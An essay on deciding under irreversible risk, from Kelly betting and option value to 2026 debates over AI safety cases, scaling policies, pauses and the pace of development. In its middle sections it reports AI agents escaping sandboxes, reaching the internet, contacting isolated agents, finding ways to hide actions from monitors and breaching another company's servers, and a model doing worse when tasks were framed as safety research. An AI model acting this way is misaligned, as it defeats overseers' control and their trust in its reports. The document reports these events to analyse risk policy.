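Someone who takes a 1 per cent chance of ruin once will very probably be fine. If they take the same chance 100 times, their probability of surviving every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If 100 different people each take the chance once, about 99 of them survive. The average over many people is therefore a misleading guide to what happens to one person who keeps taking the risk, as humanity does.

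If every attempt carries the same chance of ruin, ruin becomes almost certain eventually. But if each attempt teaches people enough to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays limited. With a 1 per cent risk on the first attempt, 0.5 per cent on the second and so on, they have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the whole series, however long it lasts. Long-run survival therefore depends less on the first risk than on whether people keep learning how to reduce the risk of later attempts.

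### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake when the odds are favourable. If a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 75 per cent and loses it otherwise, each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives the highest average return. A gambler who starts with $1,000 and does this for five rounds will have about $7,600 on average, but this average combines a 24 per cent chance of $32,000 with a 76 per cent chance of nothing. After 50 rounds, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million.

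Kelly's rule is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. If *p* is the probability of winning a double-or-nothing bet and *f* is the share of wealth staked, the growth rate to maximise is:

*p* × log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*)

The best share is 2*p* − 1, which here is half. As *f* approaches 1, the second part of the formula falls without limit, and no gain in the first part can make up for it.

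| Share staked each round | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | Ruin |

A gambler who stakes 90 per cent of their money on every bet never quite goes broke but almost always ends up poor, even though the odds are excellent.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to civilisation in 2023. He was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that campaigners against nuclear power did great harm by making the world burn more fossil fuel. Alexander agreed, and he thinks technology is a very good bet overall because society could withstand its losses on leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance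 of going well, they will probably have some accidents and become much richer. With ten like AI at the same odds, everyone has one chance in 1,024 of surviving, because all ten have to go well.

Several readers objected that Kelly's rule isn't a general law of rational choice. It maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which suits someone who cares less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Someone who valued every dollar equally should stake everything each time. Taken literally, the logarithm also makes total loss infinitely bad, so the rule would exclude any bet that could end in ruin. Alexander doesn't go that far, since he accepts that the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a deadly germ and doesn't think people should have refused it.

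Other readers pointed out that the result in his example depends mostly on the even odds. If each of the ten technologies had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about one in 100,000. Another reader thought Kelly's rule supported AI research, because it lets a gambler make a long series of small bets and raise the stakes if they go well. This is also the reasoning behind iterative deployment.

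That last objection is a good one as long as each step puts only part of the world at risk. A gambler can follow the advice to stake less by holding back half their money, but humanity cannot do the same at a first critical try, because it has no way to keep half of itself out of a superintelligence's reach. People can still improve the odds, make fewer such bets or wait until they know more.

### What waiting is worth

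In 1974, economists began to calculate the value of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible step can be right even for someone with no particular dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher wrote about wild land. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If people are likely to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

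Suppose a technology is safe with a probability of 95 per cent, in which case it yields 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise it causes a permanent loss of 200. Deploying it now is worth:

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9

If people wait for one period and learn the truth, they give up the first 10 but deploy the technology only if it is safe:

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is therefore slightly better. The result changes if waiting teaches them nothing, or if they could stop the harm.

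| Situation | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 200, and waiting reveals the truth | 9 | 9.5 |
| Permanent loss of 200, and waiting reveals nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The harm costs only 10 and people can stop it, and waiting reveals the truth | 18.5 | 9.5 |

In the second case, deploying after the wait would be worth −0.5, because the danger would be the same but only one period of benefits would remain. Not deploying at all would then be better, because it is worth 0.

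Small changes in the assumptions reverse the case for waiting in this example. If the probability that the technology is safe is 96 per cent instead of 95, deploying now is worth 11.2 and waiting only 9.6. Real tests also make mistakes. If the probability of safety stays at 95 per cent but the test during the waiting period catches only 90 per cent of dangerous technologies, waiting is worth 8.5, which is less than deploying now. The test has to catch more than 95 per cent of them to justify the delay.

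A larger loss makes the choice clearer. If the permanent loss is 2,000, deploying now is worth −81, so nobody should do it. The choice is then between waiting for a good test and giving up the technology, and waiting is better if the test catches more than about 90 per cent of the dangerous cases. Whatever the size of the loss, a delay is useful because of what people learn during it, so a pause without research gives up the benefits of the technology and gains nothing.

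### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, which do more damage the more capable it is, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. One of their examples is schools that still depend on AI after people discover that it harms students' learning.

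In their model, an industry should switch only when:

immediate gain > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being unable to switch back

As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, they start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, they put the chance at about 8 per cent, and after 40 years at about 3 per cent. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch to the new technology first, and adoption should speed up later. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, adopting the new one everywhere should take about 40 years.

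If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. Faster progress can justify slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging, and because a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If it is small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

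Left to themselves, companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they would bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong industries, since a use that harms democracy could be very profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by industry, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a longer safety record.

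They call the paper a first attempt, and two of its assumptions limit how far it applies to superintelligence. They treat every year without a disaster as evidence that AI is safe, but a misaligned system would also cause no disasters while it waited for a chance to win. They also ask how fast industries should adopt AI, not how fast developers should build it. A superintelligence running on its developer's computers might seize power before any industry had adopted it.

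Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls their kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI in the real world. If people learn by doing, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harms.

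Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 25 per cent chance that it also does damage of 5 in each. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.25 × 5, or −0.25. But if everyone uses AI in that period, the government will know by the second whether it is harmful. If it is, the government stops it, and if it isn't, people gain another 1. The second period therefore has an expected value of 0.75, which brings the total to 0.5, so the government should accept the expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn.

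If the government can't reverse the decision, the same plan is worth −0.5, because a harmful technology keeps doing damage after everyone knows about it. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that someone optimistic about AI should hold back when adoption is irreversible. He adds that someone slightly pessimistic might still use AI on a small scale to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

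The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it, as many drugs and building materials do, and less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. When test results transfer poorly, his remedy is to learn in the real world, which doesn't help if the first failure there is ruinous. He is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and largely sets aside fears of catastrophe from more general AI.

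### Economic growth against extinction

Option value depends on how bad the permanent loss would be. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the possible extinction of humanity against the prospect of becoming much richer. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. He says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

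His rule is to keep using AI as long as:

growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption in Jones's example is about $40,000, so the right-hand side is about 6. The left-hand side is larger, at 10, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money, so the right-hand side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

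How soon it gets there depends on how quickly the value people place on extra money falls as they grow richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Coefficient | How long to use AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would bring only limited satisfaction, so they should accept far less risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the left-hand side falls to 5 and they shouldn't use AI at all, whichever row of the table applies. Economists use all of these coefficients, and nobody knows whether the yearly risk is closer to 1 or 2 per cent, so the model can't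 settle whether the risk is worth taking.

Jones finds one important exception, which is when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. People would then be risking years of life to gain more of them, and extra years don't lose their appeal as quickly as extra money does. Large risks can therefore be worth taking even for people who care little about becoming richer.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked what people should pay to reduce the danger if AI is coming anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones allows for the likelihood that much of the money would achieve little, and still finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in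 most of the cases he considers. His central estimate is 15.8 per cent. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent.

The weak point in Jones's calculation is his assumption about how much safety the money would buy. In his central case, he assumes that people could eliminate at most half the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that. No data support these figures. If the risk is very low and the spending doesn't work, he finds it best to spend nothing.

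Neither the $100,000 nor the 15.8 per cent includes any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider this an advantage in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. If governments counted everyone who might ever live, the argument would require them to reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments can't base policy on that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on reducing the risk than they do now.

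### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of these methods need a probability, and the person who calculates it may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when the answer is very small. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

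P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The second part of the sum is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The first part is one in a billion, so the real risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

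A 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on them.

Physicists have made such a mistake in a calculation about the end of the world. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one step was wrong.

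The collider's safety report relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. This argument suffered from survivorship bias, since people would observe a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, and when they corrected the argument, the risk came out even lower than before. The mistake did no harm, but people had relied on a flawed report for the five years the collider had been running.

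Ord and colleagues recommend supporting such calculations with several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. The safety report for CERN's Large Hadron Collider used three to address the fear that the machine would create a black hole. The first was that any black hole would evaporate. The second was that a stable one was unlikely to be dangerous only when made in a collider. If both were wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars still showed that black holes would swallow the Earth too slowly to matter. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no independent argument to fall back on if their calculation was wrong.

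The formula matters when a developer claims that a system is extremely safe. Suppose the developer calculates that several safeguards will all fail at once only once in a billion uses. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the safeguards share an overlooked weakness, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster in that case, the risk is about one in 10,000. The formula makes little difference to most estimates of the risk from AI, because they are already high. A small chance of error might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent, and the error could as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated.

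### The risks of holding back

Delay also causes losses that nobody can undo. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) compares giving up superintelligence to abolishing nuclear weapons, and describes both as dangerous. People who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it, and delay might allow another catastrophe that AI could have prevented.

We can roughly estimate how much safer a delay would have to make AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The same calculation can include other disasters. One of Alexander's readers imagined a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation within a century.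 If AI would remove that danger at once, a ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point to the risk of ruin. On both estimates, a delay would be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, but not if the improvement were slight.

Some precautions don't require much delay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should make radical efforts to keep their choices open, because technology often develops faster than laws and regulations. A government that prepares to regulate AI and later finds that it doesn't need to has lost much less than one that gave up the technology.

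Another objection is that rivals may not wait. In the option-value example, a rival might deploy the same technology while a cautious developer waits, and if the technology is dangerous, the cautious developer suffers the loss of 200 anyway. If *r* is the chance that the rival goes ahead, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*r*. This is more than the 9 from deploying immediately only if *r* is below 5 per cent.

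Competition can make it rational to deploy something that everyone expects to do harm. Suppose the chance of danger is 20 per cent instead of 5. If two developers both wait, they get 8 each, and if both deploy, they get −24 each. But a developer who waits while the other deploys gets −32, because it shares the danger and misses the first period's benefits. Each should therefore wait if it is confident that the other will, and deploy if it is not. The objection is correct that waiting alone may achieve little, but both developers are better off if both wait, so they have a strong reason to find ways of assuring each other that they will.

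The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broadest objection in his criticism of the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein argued that this rules out everything, including precaution. A regulator who holds back a new drug may let patients die without it, and a ban on nuclear power may lead to more deaths from coal smoke. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He still favoured a narrower principle for catastrophes that takes the downsides of precautions into account, and he agreed that avoiding irreversible harm is worth some sacrifice.

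Ord and colleagues answered a similar complaint, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They replied that nobody has any idea how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. A remote possibility should affect a decision only when there is some reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than the other. People have described in detail how a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and also how a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could do so if nobody builds an AI that might have prevented it. A rule against ruin can't be used to choose between these risks, so people have to estimate how large each one is and how much a delay would change it.

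## Managing a risk that allows no second attempt

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that people usually become safer by taking risks and recovering from their mistakes. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes its opening contrast between two ways of managing risk, "trial and error, and trial without error." Wildavsky called trial without error "anticipation", in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them before they do damage. He preferred "resilience", the ability to cope with unforeseen dangers and recover from them. A passage that marhar (2007) copied from a magazine article illustrates the difference with medicine. Forbidding the sale of a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

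Wildavsky thought people foresee dangers badly, so a society that relies on anticipating them wastes much of its effort. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, which leaves more faults uncorrected. Suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who aren't used to it.

He kept to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A few days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine, Wildavsky (1979) wrote that the breakdown showed that accidents are part of life and did not refute his claim that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. But the accident had ruined one reactor and left everyone able to study it. Resilience depends on people surviving to learn from an accident, so Wildavsky's argument is strongest where many people will survive.

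Wildavsky recognized exceptions to his general preference for resilience. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society whose members had lost confidence in their institutions, or saw the world as so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover." The passage describes people's view of their situation, which may be wrong. In the 1988 book he again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. People therefore have to decide whether superintelligence is one of the exceptions before they can apply his preference for resilience to it.

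### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think AI is a risk that allows no second attempt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting organisations to use them. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could kill people.

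Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. A very capable system may have little power, and they expect companies to trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well on minor ones. Since experts disagree about the dangers, they favour measures that limit the damage whoever turns out to be right, such as stronger defences and incident reporting. They oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands because that would create single points of failure.

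This argument depends on people having time to react, and on AI systems not gaining power faster than people can take it away. The events of July 2026 are mixed evidence. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers although nobody there had trusted them with anything, so a system can gain access without people granting it. But the two companies showed resilience by recovering, finding out what had happened and strengthening their defences.

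In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The two sides agreed that an AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next few years. They also agreed that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor still didn't expect such an AI soon. Their case for resilience therefore depends on their own forecast, and they accept that it would need rethinking if that forecast proved wrong.

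Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, organisations may still adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but slow adoption won't protect against a system that becomes dangerous on its developer's own computers.

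### Rehearsing in steps

People who get only one attempt need other ways to find their mistakes while they can still correct them. One is to rehearse as much of the attempt as possible, as NASA did before Apollo 11. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage. It relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring at first, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment later.

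OpenAI also rehearsed escapes in late September, when it paused its most advanced training and set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

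One of the flaws was in Brotli, a tool that much of the web uses to compress data. Its developers had fixed the fault in February without realising it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that METR and Redwood Research had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

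This is a good use of rehearsal, because a real escape through any of these holes could have done much more harm. It has two weaknesses. The agents could find only the holes that present models are able to find, so a more capable successor might escape through one they missed. The agents also have to try their hardest, and if they fail to escape, a developer can't easily tell whether the sandbox is secure or they made too little effort. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research.

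### Arguing for safety before acting

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. The developer has to show in advance why the system is safe, so regulators or critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

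A developer's case that its AI is safe has to change as systems improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes how this applies to the risk that an AI inside a laboratory might sabotage its developer's work. While the risk is only just plausible, the developer can argue mainly that the system isn't capable enough to carry out the sabotage. Later, the developer will probably also need to restrict and monitor what the system does, and show that it doesn't tend to deceive people. Once AI does much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

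In September, OpenAI proposed requiring documents of this kind before training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it is where some of the trouble of 2026 began. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers:

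- give several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, the power to veto a training run;
- pause a run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time;
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and block progress above a set level.

The list comes from two reports, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its last item addresses the suspicion that models behave better when they recognise a test.

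OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced them. The September guidelines don't cover deployment, and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. An outside reviewer could reduce this conflict of interest but would still depend on the quality of the evidence. The Comet, for example, returned to service in March 1954 with what amounted to a safety case, but the key test behind it was misleading.

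### Deciding in advance when to stop

People can decide calmly what would make them stop if they set the rule before they have spent the money or promised the product to customers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of leading AI companies described conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known example. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for the safeguards in place.

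Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment. Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now promises the following:

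| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
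| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | Try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who accept the one-chance argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table leaves out. Both statements leave the decision to Anthropic, whereas the old rule was binding.

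The change disappointed people who had trusted the old rule. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would judge for itself whether the benefits outweighed the risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion, one participant accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to the mast, as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times.

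Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound, since a company that waits alone may achieve little. But if every company reasons this way, none of them has a reason to stop in a close race. The new policy does require more openness. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

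A company that writes its own stopping rule can also revise it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had admitted that it was getting harder to be confident that its models were below an important threshold for automating AI research. In July it revised the new policy's threshold for such research so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools were keeping up a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic argued that in this case the trend might continue without speeding up. There may be good reasons for each revision, but a rule does little to restrain a company that can change it this easily.

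OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its stopping rule and covers dangers that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable." *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The framework contributed to OpenAI's first pause in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Both decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The 11-day pause in September followed another incident,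 in which a model in training got onto the internet.

Both pauses followed survivable failures, so they are closer to Wildavsky's resilience than to anticipation. They also showed that a rule works only if somebody can carry it out. Stopping the model in September took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each research project to have its own switch. People still have to notice the problem and give the order, and a model must not be able to interfere with the control.

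OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of anticipation, because the company acted on evidence about what might happen before any customer had used the model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the model had already been trained, so the decision could reduce only the risks of releasing it.

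### Limiting access

A developer can also release a system but restrict who uses it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that it was the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking, and that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Because OpenAI still has the weights, it can change these limits later. Restricting access therefore preserves option value, but it also withholds useful tools from some honest defenders.

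Elon Musk would rely more heavily on keeping new abilities from the public. He thought companies could do this, but that research was unlikely to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities could work against criminals who want to use a model. It does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the laboratory, and fewer outsiders would know what the most capable systems can do.

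The model's access to the world therefore matters as much as people's access to the model. OpenAI now thinks it should train its most advanced models with no live internet connection. It can't keep a model offline permanently, because a model that can't reach anything isn't much use. Employees who work with the model may connect it to the internet, their messages, the company's code and its internal systems. Each step towards using the model weakens any safeguard that depends on isolation.

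### Keeping any one system from causing a final loss

Joe Carlsmith advised keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI. A company can apply the same idea by not relying on any single safeguard. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can stop the harm or raise an alarm. This works well if the layers fail for different reasons. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models and the models they monitor come from similar training, they may have the same faults, and a defending model may fail to report behaviour that it would have engaged in itself.

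Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more direct approach in November, calling for common standards to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Governments or companies could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level.

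If such a limit worked, nobody would have to make the first critical try until people were ready. But a model's capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more capable without passing the limit. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limit.

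### The dispute over pace

These practices all take time, so the argument in late 2026 turned to how fast companies should develop AI. Amodei's September essay linked its central phrase to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and called on companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models. He was worried about AI's role in speeding up its own development and about the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

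Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what others did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments to seek an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and wanted to keep restrictions on advanced chip exports. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and also promised to admit outside evaluators.

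In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers can change the odds by working carefully. He still thought a complete stop was neither possible nor desirable. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says it made independently of any safety incidents.

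In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that this will be enough later. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that others copy its safety practices, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Thezvi thinks spreading those practices isn't worth the speedup if even the best ones are "woefully inadequate."

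In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty that would put advanced chips under supervision and ban research into more powerful AI everywhere. Countries would be prepared to use force as a last resort to uphold it. They don't think a company can make superintelligence safe by going more slowly with present methods.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The US administration also opposed slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins," and reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook." But at the end of September, Trump and six technology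 companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

People can hold some of these positions without believing that there is only one chance, but other positions depend on accepting or rejecting that belief.

| Position | How it depends on the one-chance argument |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: stop | Needs it, including the claim that work on weaker systems won't teach people enough |
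| Altman and Brockman: limit capability | Needs the claim that people might not regain control once they lost it |
| Amodei: slow down | Would stand without it if problems grow faster than people can correct them |
| Zuckerberg: let each company judge | Needs it to be false or every company to be careful, since one fatal failure would be enough |
| US administration: win the race | Needs the winner to stay in control of what it builds |
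| Narayanan and Kapoor: build resilience | Needs failures to remain survivable |

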